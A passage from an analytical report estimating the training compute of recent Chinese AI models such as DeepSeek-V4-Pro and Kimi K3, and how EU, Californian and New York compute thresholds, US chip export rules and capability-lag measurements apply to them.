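10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

If Moonshot trained K3 on the same amount of text as K2, training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as V4-Pro by the simple formula. With V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and with 50 trillion, 3.1 × 10^25. K3 is probably above 10^25, because Moonshot would have had little reason to train a model with three times K2's active parameters on less text than K2. To be above 10^26, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, almost five times as many as V4-Pro.

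Moonshot's likely chip supply also makes 10^26 FLOP implausible. Tencent's analysts guess that Moonshot's resources resemble DeepSeek's, with several thousand chips equivalent to the H100's generation but no large installations of the newer GB200 systems. If the main run lasted four months and each chip averaged a third of its peak 16-bit speed, as V3's chips apparently did, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 5,900 chips, which fits the guess. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29,000 chips, far more than the analysts think Moonshot has.

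Moonshot claims that K3's design and training methods made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes the gain as converting compute into intelligence more effectively, which means a better model for the same number of operations. K3 did not need fewer operations per token than a model of its size normally would, so the claimed gain does not lower its operation count.

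Post-training may account for a larger share of K3's total training compute than it did of R1's. Moonshot trained K3 to carry out long tasks with software tools, running each attempt in a sandbox, an isolated temporary computer where the model could install programs and change files. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes during training and evaluation, according to *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (许, 2026). The sandboxes run on ordinary processors and are idle up to 98 per cent of the time while the model generates text, which uses most of the compute.

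Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much text that was. If, for illustration, each sandbox generated 50,000 tokens, the total would be 2.6 trillion. Generating those tokens and then training on them would take eight operations per active parameter per token, or about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a tenth of the compute for a pre-training run on 33 trillion tokens. By comparison, R1's extra training used at most about 3 per cent of V3's training compute. The illustrative total is too high if many of the sandboxes were used only for testing, and too low if long tasks ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

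### Models with only a known total size

Epoch's list ends in mid-2025, so it leaves out the newest models from Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and Xiaomi. For some recent Chinese models, press reports give total parameter counts but not active ones. Tencent's analysts put Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba previewed in July 2026, at 2.4 trillion parameters. Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model* gives 1.6 trillion for LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, and 2.7 trillion for a model MiniMax planned to release in the second half of 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, builds on a model with 750 billion parameters, and the planned GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

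A model's total parameter count allows only a rough guess, because the formula uses the number of parameters active for each token. The DeepSeek and Kimi models above use between 3 and 5.5 per cent of their parameters for each token. If the other companies' models use a similar share, training on the following numbers of tokens would bring them to 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters at 3 to 5.5% | Tokens needed for 10^25 FLOP |
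|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.4 | 750 billion | 23 to 41 billion | 40 to 74 trillion |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | 48 to 88 billion | 19 to 35 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 72 to 132 billion | 13 to 23 trillion |
| MiniMax's planned model | 2.7 trillion | 81 to 149 billion | 11 to 21 trillion |
| GLM-5.5 (planned) | 3 trillion | 90 to 165 billion | 10 to 19 trillion |

These estimates rest on an assumption, and a developer could choose a share outside the range. Still, DeepSeek trained both V4 models on more than 30 trillion tokens. With that much text, GLM-5.4 would stay below 10^25 FLOP, LongCat-2.0 would be near or above it, and the three larger models would pass it. None would reach 10^26 FLOP without at least 100 trillion tokens. The flagship models of several Chinese companies are thus passing the European threshold because of their size, but they remain far below the American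 one.

Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, the company can offer a competitive model below 10^25 FLOP while its larger one is delayed.

### American models beside them

Public estimates provide better evidence that Chinese models fall below 10^26 FLOP than that American models exceed it, though both are commonly believed.

| Model (developer) | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence |
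|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | high |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | high |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | low |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 | speculative |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | speculative |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | not stated |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | probably less than GPT-4.5 | no figure |

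All the estimates are from Epoch. Only the two xAI models are clearly above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch also lists OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as probably above 10^25 FLOP but gives no figure for either, so the list doesn't show whether they exceed 10^26.

Epoch found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more of its effort into post-training a smaller model. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is below 10^26 FLOP, which would put GPT-5 below that threshold too. However, the estimate is based on benchmark scores and is too uncertain to show which side of the threshold either model falls on.

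Most closed American models of 2026 have no public estimate of training compute, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that Moonshot says still outperform K3 overall. Their developers have far more chips than Moonshot, so it is reasonable to suppose that some of these models passed 10^26 FLOP. But this is an inference from resources, and GPT-5 is an example of how such an inference can be wrong. Claiming that SB 53 covers a particular American model requires the developer's own figure or its acknowledgement that it trained a frontier model, not just a leaderboard rank.

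The largest known Chinese training runs are still far smaller than the largest known US run. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as K3 would have used if it was trained on 33 trillion tokens, and about 50 times as much as V4-Pro.

### Growth in China and elsewhere

In January 2025, Epoch AI measured how fast the gap in training compute between Chinese models and others was widening. For China and the rest of the world separately, it took the ten models with the most training compute at each point in time and kept those that work with language, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Training compute had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year in China since late 2021, and by a factor of 4.8 a year elsewhere since 2018.

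These rates depend somewhat on the method. Using only the largest model at each point gave 3.1 and 4.2, and another way of fitting the trend gave 3.5 for China. Epoch calculated that the Chinese trend would take about two years to reach the level the others had already reached, or one and a half years at the faster rate. Two years of 2.9-fold annual growth corresponds to a gap of about eightfold at the start of 2025.

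The newer models allow only a rough update of the growth rate, which differs by developer. The compute used in DeepSeek's largest training run grew 2.9-fold in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro, or about 2.2-fold a year, which is slower than Epoch's Chinese trend. Moonshot's grew three- to tenfold in the year from K2 to K3, depending on how many tokens K3 was trained on, but from a low starting level.

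The largest known Chinese training run has hardly grown since 2024. Epoch put Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP that year, and K3 may have used about the same amount two years later. If that maximum had kept growing 2.9-fold a year from the end of 2024, a Chinese company would have trained a model with about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2026. Growth may have slowed because developers moved to mixture-of-experts models with few active parameters, which reduces the compute of each run. Or the companies with the most chips may no longer publish enough for outsiders to see the growth. ByteDance's later models, for example, are not in Epoch's list.

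American growth is also hard to track after early 2025. Grok 4 used only slightly more training compute than Grok 3, and GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor. The 4.8-fold rate was measured over the years up to January 2025. Public figures since then don't follow that trend, but they aren't enough to show that it has ended.

### How access to chips limits the largest runs

Chinese developers have adapted to having fewer chips. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said early in 2026 that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so had to concentrate on research and efficiency, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Sparse models, lower-precision arithmetic and more efficient attention all give better results from a limited number of operations, but they don't provide the compute for a 10^26 FLOP training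 run.

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to ship H100 chips to China. Chinese companies could still train models on such chips by renting them in data centres abroad. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, operators outside the United States need a licence to provide Chinese companies with advanced computing above the equivalent of about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying US companies.

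The 750-chip level is low for a large training run. At a third of their peak speed, 750 H100s perform about 7.8 × 10^24 operations in a year, so they would take 15 months to reach 10^25 FLOP and almost 13 years to reach 10^26. A developer that wants to finish in four months needs about 2,900 chips for the European threshold and 29,000 for the American one. Any single overseas arrangement that could produce a new flagship model in reasonable time will therefore need a licence.

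The rule has not yet cut off existing arrangements. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, the Commerce Department said in guidance of 1 December that some operators already providing such services need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The department said it would decide case by case. How many licences it grants will matter more than the rule's threshold, and no decisions are known yet.

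Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on foreign data centres, while other companies combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Moonshot rents computing power for training and prefers foreign providers, according to a Reuters source. If it loses all foreign access, the company reportedly expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more. That could delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until about mid-2027.

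Moonshot has reportedly looked for more capacity in Europe, but the same licence requirement would apparently apply there, since a European data centre with advanced American chips is also outside the United States. The Information reported that Moonshot also dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, $150 million would buy about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A company would not spend all of that on one training run, since it also needs chips for experiments and for serving users, but the comparison shows that Moonshot had been seeking computing power on nearly the scale of the American threshold.

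The delay to GLM-5.5 is weaker evidence about chips. Z.ai had planned to release the model in November 2026 but missed that date. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' measures against distillation, which preceded the rule, and said the rule could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. All these details come from unnamed people, and neither Z.ai nor Moonshot had responded to Reuters before publication.

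Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, told VOA that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training, and so the smaller updates between flagship releases, while limits on remote computing affect the large pre-training runs. Since pre-training makes up most of a large model's compute, those limits more directly affect when a Chinese model might pass 10^26 FLOP.

The alternative is to train on Chinese chips. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on its own Ascend chips, so a run of about 10^25 FLOP was possible without Nvidia in 2025. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on training systems. Triolo said China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity, and called 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether such systems can sustain long runs. Reuters' source said capacity in China could not replace what Moonshot would lose abroad.

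### When a Chinese run might pass 10^26

If K3 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP in July 2026, reaching 10^26 would require a fivefold increase. In a simple projection using Epoch's older growth rate for Chinese models of 2.9 times a year, that would take a year and a half, until early 2028. At 3.5 times a year, it would take until late 2027. DeepSeek would need until early 2029 if it kept to its slower pace from V3 to V4-Pro.

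Kimi K4 could in principle reach 10^26 FLOP sooner, because a fivefold increase over K3 is within the range of Moonshot's last jump. Training it would require about 29,000 H100-class chips for four months, roughly 40 times the level at which the American rule begins to apply. Without licences, Moonshot would have to find most of that capacity in China. GLM-5.5 is less likely to reach the threshold, since even a 3-trillion-parameter model would need at least 100 trillion tokens.

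The year 2028 is a reasonable central guess for a documented Chinese training run above 10^26 FLOP, and strict licensing would delay it. An undocumented run could come earlier or may already have happened. ByteDance is the most likely company to have carried out such a run, because it was the only Chinese developer Epoch named among those known to have enough hardware for large-scale training.

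## What the laws count and whom they bind

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider of any general-purpose AI model, and heavier duties on the provider of a systemic-risk model. The provider is the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, usually its developer. A Chinese developer whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP therefore still has some duties in the EU. The Californian and New York laws place no duties on a developer whose models all stay below 10^26 FLOP.

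The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 33 times that much compute. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces this part of the Act according to its own interpretation.

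Every provider must document its model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a policy on EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

The legal test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute is not itself the test, but the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows that the law still contained this presumption on 27 July 2026, after that summer's amendments. The Commission can change the threshold, which its *General-purpose AI obligations under the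 AI Act* describes as "currently under review".

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that its model will pass it. Under the guidelines, providers are expected to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, since they plan their chips and data in advance. If the estimate is below 10^25, the provider must keep tracking the total throughout development. The notification must state the compute to two significant figures and explain how it was estimated.

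Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider can argue in the same notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. According to the Commission, the provider can show, for instance with benchmark results, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It cannot rely on safeguards, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. The heavier duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

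The Commission's standard for "most advanced" changes over time, so a model has a better chance of rebutting the presumption if it is well behind the leaders when its developer notifies the Commission. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25. Both factors would help DeepSeek's case for V4-Pro, which is at most slightly above the threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model about three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning. It is uncertain whether that gap is large enough, because the guidelines set no minimum lag.

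### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model with training compute below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, and the European Commission's *Recital 111*, from the Act's preamble, gives examples: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and private users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can use.

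Critics say that Chinese models match the best American ones with less compute. Any model that does so meets the main condition for the Commission to designate it under this power. The Commission has less reason to designate a model that does not match them, but the complaint about unequal treatment is also weaker in that case.

The threshold still creates some inequality. The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP has the heavier duties from the moment the model passes the threshold, and has to show why they should not apply. For an equally capable model below 10^25, the Commission has to make the case for the duties, and they start only when it informs the provider of its decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. A Chinese developer below the threshold would benefit from the delay and from the Commission's limited staff time, but so would an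 American developer with an equally efficient model.

The Act's wording could also cover such a model without a designation. Article 51 classifies any model with high-impact capabilities as a systemic-risk model, and passing 10^25 FLOP is only one way to establish those capabilities. But the Commission still has to specify, in further legislation, the benchmarks for measuring them. Until it does, a developer has to notify the Commission only if its model passes the compute threshold or the developer has substantially modified a systemic-risk model. A developer with a strong model trained on 5 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore wait for the Commission to act.

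### Developers outside the EU

The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Placing a model on the market includes offering it through an app, a website or a cloud service, and uploading it to a public repository from which people in the EU can download it. Releasing the weights for free does not exempt a Chinese company. A developer that uploads its model to another company's repository also remains the provider. In late August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among them, though the Commission named none.

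A developer might supply its model only outside the EU, to a customer that builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. The Commission still considers the developer the provider unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU. If the developer has done so, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the duties for the model, even though it did not train the model. A Chinese developer can thus avoid the Act by giving up the European market.

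### What open-weight developers are spared

Most of the Chinese models discussed here are open-weight, and the Act exempts some open models from part of the duties. The developer of an exempt model does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or information for companies building on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

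To qualify, the developer must publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it without charge. Licences that allow only research or require large users to buy a separate agreement do not qualify. The developer may sell optional services alongside the free model.

Systemic-risk models do not qualify for the open-weight exemption from the lighter duties. An open-weight developer that passes 10^25 FLOP therefore takes on both the lighter and the heavier duties, while a developer of closed models already has the lighter ones. Passing the threshold adds more duties for the Chinese companies that release their weights than for American companies that keep theirs private.

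### What counts as training compute

The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and its preamble includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produced. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines then deal with particular cases:

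| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the model itself | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters become part of the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model used in distillation | No |
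| Training reward models, which score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Research that contributes only through what people learn from it | No |
| Testing the model's abilities or risks | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Experiments with designs and methods, such as trying out 8-bit arithmetic on smaller models, do not count toward DeepSeek-V3's legal total, even if DeepSeek's research used more than 10^25 operations in all. DeepSeek would have to count the computing used to generate private data for V3's post-training, including rejected answers, but not the computing used to train the model that wrote those answers.

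The guidelines also count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer gains no legal advantage from using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

The guidelines also define a model broadly. Its lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes any further development by the same company. Caroli's question was whether R1 counts as mere fine-tuning. Under the guidelines, R1 is a later stage of V3, and DeepSeek is the provider of both. DeepSeek therefore adds R1's post-training compute to V3's total, which stays below half of 10^25 FLOP.

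Because the total is cumulative, a series of updates could push a model over the threshold. Training V3 has taken up to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so DeepSeek would have to train it on another 26 trillion tokens to reach 10^25. A company planning that much extra training would more likely start a new model, whose total would begin at zero.

### Distillation and other companies' models

The rule on teacher models matters most for the Chinese case. If a developer trains its model on the private outputs of a stronger American model, the general rule appears to require it to count the operations that produced those outputs, even if they ran on the American company's chips. The developer does not have to count the operations that trained the American model.

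The outputs themselves add very little compute. R1's fine-tuning data came to about 4.3 billion tokens. A model with a trillion active parameters would have used about 9 × 10^21 FLOP to write them all, less than a thousandth of the European threshold. Distillation can transfer abilities that took the teacher's developer more than 10^25 FLOP to create, while barely changing the student's legal total.

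The exclusion makes practical sense because a developer usually cannot find out how much compute trained another company's model. If the teacher's training compute counted, everyone who trained on its outputs might have to include an unknown amount larger than their own training compute. But the exclusion also applies when a developer distils its own model and knows the amount exactly.

The Commission considers a company that fine-tunes another's model to be a provider only if its changes took more than a third of the original model's training compute. That threshold is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 3.2 × 10^24 for V4-Pro. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other. A company that exceeds the threshold on a systemic-risk model takes on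 the heavier duties.

These rules leave a gap just below the threshold. If the developer of a model trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP trains it with another 10^24, the total passes 10^25 and the developer must notify the Commission. If a different company does the same training, it adds only about a tenth of the original compute, less than the third set by the Commission's rule, so it does not become a provider. The original developer is not responsible for the change either. No one then has automatic duties for a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, though the one-third rule is only indicative and the Commission could assess the case individually.

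### DeepSeek-V4-Pro under the EU rules

The simple formula puts V4-Pro's pre-training at 9.70 × 10^24 FLOP, which leaves this margin:

10^25 − 9.70 × 10^24 ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

How quickly further work would use up the margin depends on whether V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, is generating tokens, training on them, or doing both, as in reinforcement learning.

| Further work on V4-Pro | FLOP per token | Tokens that use up the margin |
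|---|---|---|
| Generating private training data | 9.8 × 10^10 | 3.0 trillion |
| Training on existing text | 2.9 × 10^11 | 1.0 trillion |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9 × 10^11 | 0.8 trillion |
| Distillation from a teacher of the same size, on the student's own answers | 4.9 × 10^11 | 0.6 trillion |

The last row covers on-policy distillation, which trained the final model on the outputs of DeepSeek's specialist models, each built for a separate field. The final model (the student) generates an answer, a specialist (the teacher) computes the probability it would have given each token, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. This takes two operations per parameter to generate the answer, two to run the teacher on it and six to train the student.

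The specialists are teachers, so on a plain reading of the guidelines DeepSeek can leave out the compute that trained them. If it had instead combined the specialists by averaging their parameters, it would have had to count all of that compute. If the final model started from one specialist's parameters rather than from the pre-trained base model, that specialist's training would also count, because its parameters became part of the model.

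The rule on teachers could decide whether V4-Pro crosses the 10^25 threshold. Suppose that four specialists each used 210 billion tokens in reinforcement learning, the upper limit for R1-Zero, and that the final distillation used another 210 billion. The specialists would have taken 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP and the distillation 1.0 × 10^23. The total would then be 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP without the specialists' training and 1.01 × 10^25 with it. The actual amounts could be several times larger or smaller.

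DeepSeek would have the stronger case for leaving out the compute used to train the specialists, unless the Commission changed its guidelines. The general rule covers all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, but the guidelines list teacher models as an exception, even where teacher and student are the same model. The argument for counting the specialists is that their training plainly contributed to the final model's capabilities. They came from the same base model, the same company trained them, and their only known purpose was to improve the final model. The Commission has said it may change the list of exceptions as technology evolves.

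V4-Pro's status probably does not depend on the question, because the simple formula omits part of the attention calculations. The Commission tells providers who estimate compute from a model's design to multiply the number of training passes by the total number of operations in each pass. It offers the simple formula as an approximation for some large dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and only where attention adds negligible compute. V4-Pro is not dense, and attention adds enough compute to bring its pre-training alone above 10^25 FLOP.

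By this count, V4-Pro passed the threshold after 31 to 32 trillion of its 33 trillion tokens, before any post-training. DeepSeek should then have notified the Commission within two weeks, or earlier if it could foresee passing the threshold. Stopping at 30 trillion tokens, about a tenth fewer, would have kept pre-training below the threshold.

DeepSeek could still have reached a lower figure in good faith. Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30 per cent of the estimate they report, so the true amount behind an estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25. This tolerance applies to the accuracy of the estimate and does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. To be sure of staying below the threshold despite a 30 per cent error, a provider would need an estimate of about 7.7 × 10^24 or less.

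V4-Pro therefore probably exceeds the threshold above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, but a different method of counting compute could put it below. DeepSeek could respond that V4-Pro is not among the most advanced models. The Commission could designate it as a systemic-risk model without determining how much compute its training used.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other modifications. Gluck compares the law with New York's in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The definitions she describes lack detailed rules like the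 Commission's on synthetic data and teacher models. None of the known Chinese models is close enough to 10^26 for such details to matter.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to bring to that level. Whatever its revenue, it must then tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report with each frontier model it releases, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. A frontier developer whose group has more than $500 million in revenue becomes a large frontier developer and must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

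The compute debate tends to overlook how differently the two tests would treat Chinese companies. A start-up with revenue below $500 million that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would have only the basic duties, while ByteDance or Alibaba would have all of them because the revenue test counts the whole group. The same difference would apply between American start-ups and technology giants. A company whose models are all below 10^26 FLOP stays outside SB 53, whatever its revenue.

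New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 with agreed amendments, has the same compute and revenue tests. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State, and exempts universities engaged in academic research. To operate a frontier model there, a large frontier developer must file a statement about itself with the state's Department of Financial Services. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it.

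An earlier version of the RAISE Act also covered some models distilled from a frontier model. Gluck lists no such clause in the amended law and describes its scope as identical to SB 53's, apart from the New York connection and the exemption for universities. Without the clause, a distilled model is covered only if it passes 10^26 FLOP itself. The clause might have covered a Chinese model trained with little compute if its developer had distilled an American model above 10^26 FLOP. New York would have had to prove the distillation, which is difficult when the developer denies it and the evidence is in another company's server records.

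### Whether nationality matters

None of these three laws exempts Chinese developers or sets a different threshold for American ones. The EU Act expressly covers providers outside the EU. SB 53 is not limited to companies based in California, and the RAISE Act applies based on where a model is used, not where its developer comes from. If a Chinese company offered New Yorkers a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have the same legal duties as an American company with the same revenue, though enforcing them is a separate problem.

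Two federal measures from the Biden administration also used the 10^26 figure, and neither is still in force. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government on models above that level. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department has rescinded, restricted exports of advanced chips and of the parameters of closed models above the same level. It treated countries differently only as destinations for American technology. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres likewise names Chinese companies to limit their access to chips, and it places no safety duties on their models or on American ones.

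### The rules applied to four models

The table uses the compute estimates already given and assumes that each developer offers its model in the EU and in both states.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 to 4.2 × 10^24 | General-purpose model with the basic duties; heavier duties only by designation | Not a frontier model |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 by the simple formula, 1.03 to 1.07 × 10^25 with attention | Probably a systemic-risk model by presumption; the provider can try to rebut it | Not a frontier model |
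| Kimi K3 | 1.0 to 3.1 × 10^25 | Very probably a systemic-risk model by presumption | Not a frontier model |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Systemic-risk model by presumption | Frontier model; the full duties apply if group revenue exceeds $500 million |

K3's position is clearer than V4-Pro's. Even if Moonshot pre-trained K3 on no more text than it used for K2, reinforcement learning on another 400 billion tokens would take the total past 10^25. The sandbox sessions in K3's post-training could easily have produced that much text, though Moonshot could leave sessions used only for testing out of the count. K3 would fall below the threshold only if Moonshot used unusually little text in both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

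Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, and the Commission applies this deadline to such models throughout their lifecycle. Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came out early enough to qualify. V4-Pro and K3 were released in April and July 2026, so their developers had to comply from the day the models entered the EU market. The developers of these two Chinese models may therefore already owe the EU's heavier duties, while the developer of Grok 3, the only American model of the four, has until August 2027.

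The table supports the objection better in California and New York. Under their laws, Grok 3 is a frontier model, but the three Chinese models are not, because they used 15 to 140 times less compute. Whether that is unfair depends on how capable the models are.

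## Whether models trained with less compute match the American ones

The objection's second premise is that Chinese models match American ones. This could mean that a Chinese model is as capable as the best American model available on the day it comes out, or only as capable as the best one from some months earlier. In the first case, competitors would be selling equally capable models under different rules. In the second, the Chinese company is behind the leader and probably needs less compute than the leader did, because training methods have improved since then.

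Capability lag is the time between any model first reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it. Most independent measurements of the lag fall between four and eight months. Chinese models have come closer to the American leaders on some tests, particularly those that the Chinese developers chose.

### Scores on a common scale

Models are hard to compare because developers test them on different benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts them on one scale. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains how it works. A statistical model gives each AI model a capability score, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope (how sharply results improve with capability), using the values that best predict the observed results. A high score on a hard benchmark therefore counts for more than a high score on an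 easy one, and two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Part of that range comes from the timing of releases. The lag grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model comes out, and a strong release shortens it at once. In the second half of 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all released models that scored about 145. Over the same period, American scores rose from 147 (Grok 4 in July) to 154 (Gemini 3 Pro in November).

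Newer figures show a shorter lag. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That difference suggests a lag of about seven months, because the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The two averages probably disagree because the frontier moves in jumps. If a new American model raises the frontier from just below an open model's score to far above it, the difference in points is large immediately, but the lag starts from zero.

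Epoch AI's score data also include training-compute estimates for some models, which allow a direct check of the premise. Public estimates place only two American models clearly above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. The table uses Epoch's estimates to compare each with a Chinese model released at about the same time. The estimate used for Grok 3 is somewhat lower than Epoch's earlier one.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score | Uncertainty range |
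|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, updated version | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 136.5 | 132.4 to 138.3 |
| Grok 3 (beta) | April 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 | 135.4 to 140.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 | 141.9 to 148.4 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | 145.1 to 149.4 |

In both pairs, the Chinese model used about a hundredth of the compute and scored about 2 points lower, a gap equivalent to two months of progress at the frontier. The uncertainty ranges overlap. For these models, the premise that models trained with less compute match the American ones held almost exactly in 2025, and California's threshold would have covered the American models but not the Chinese models of nearly equal ability.

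But xAI's models were not the best American ones for their compute. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored 150, and Epoch speculatively estimates that it was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth of Grok 4's compute. Epoch's analysts think both Grok models were probably inefficient for their size. The comparison shows that compute and ability are only loosely related among American developers too. It does not show that Chinese models had caught up with the strongest American model, which may have been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

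### DeepSeek's tests and the government's

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, ranks V4-Pro slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning and concludes that it trails the frontier by about three to six months. The report also places V4-Pro slightly below the leading closed models on public benchmarks of agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps using software tools. In DeepSeek's internal tests of such tasks, V4-Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Claude Opus 4.5.

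The US government measured a longer lag. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, ran V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber operations, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. According to CAISI, the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report put V4-Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

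These are some of CAISI's results:

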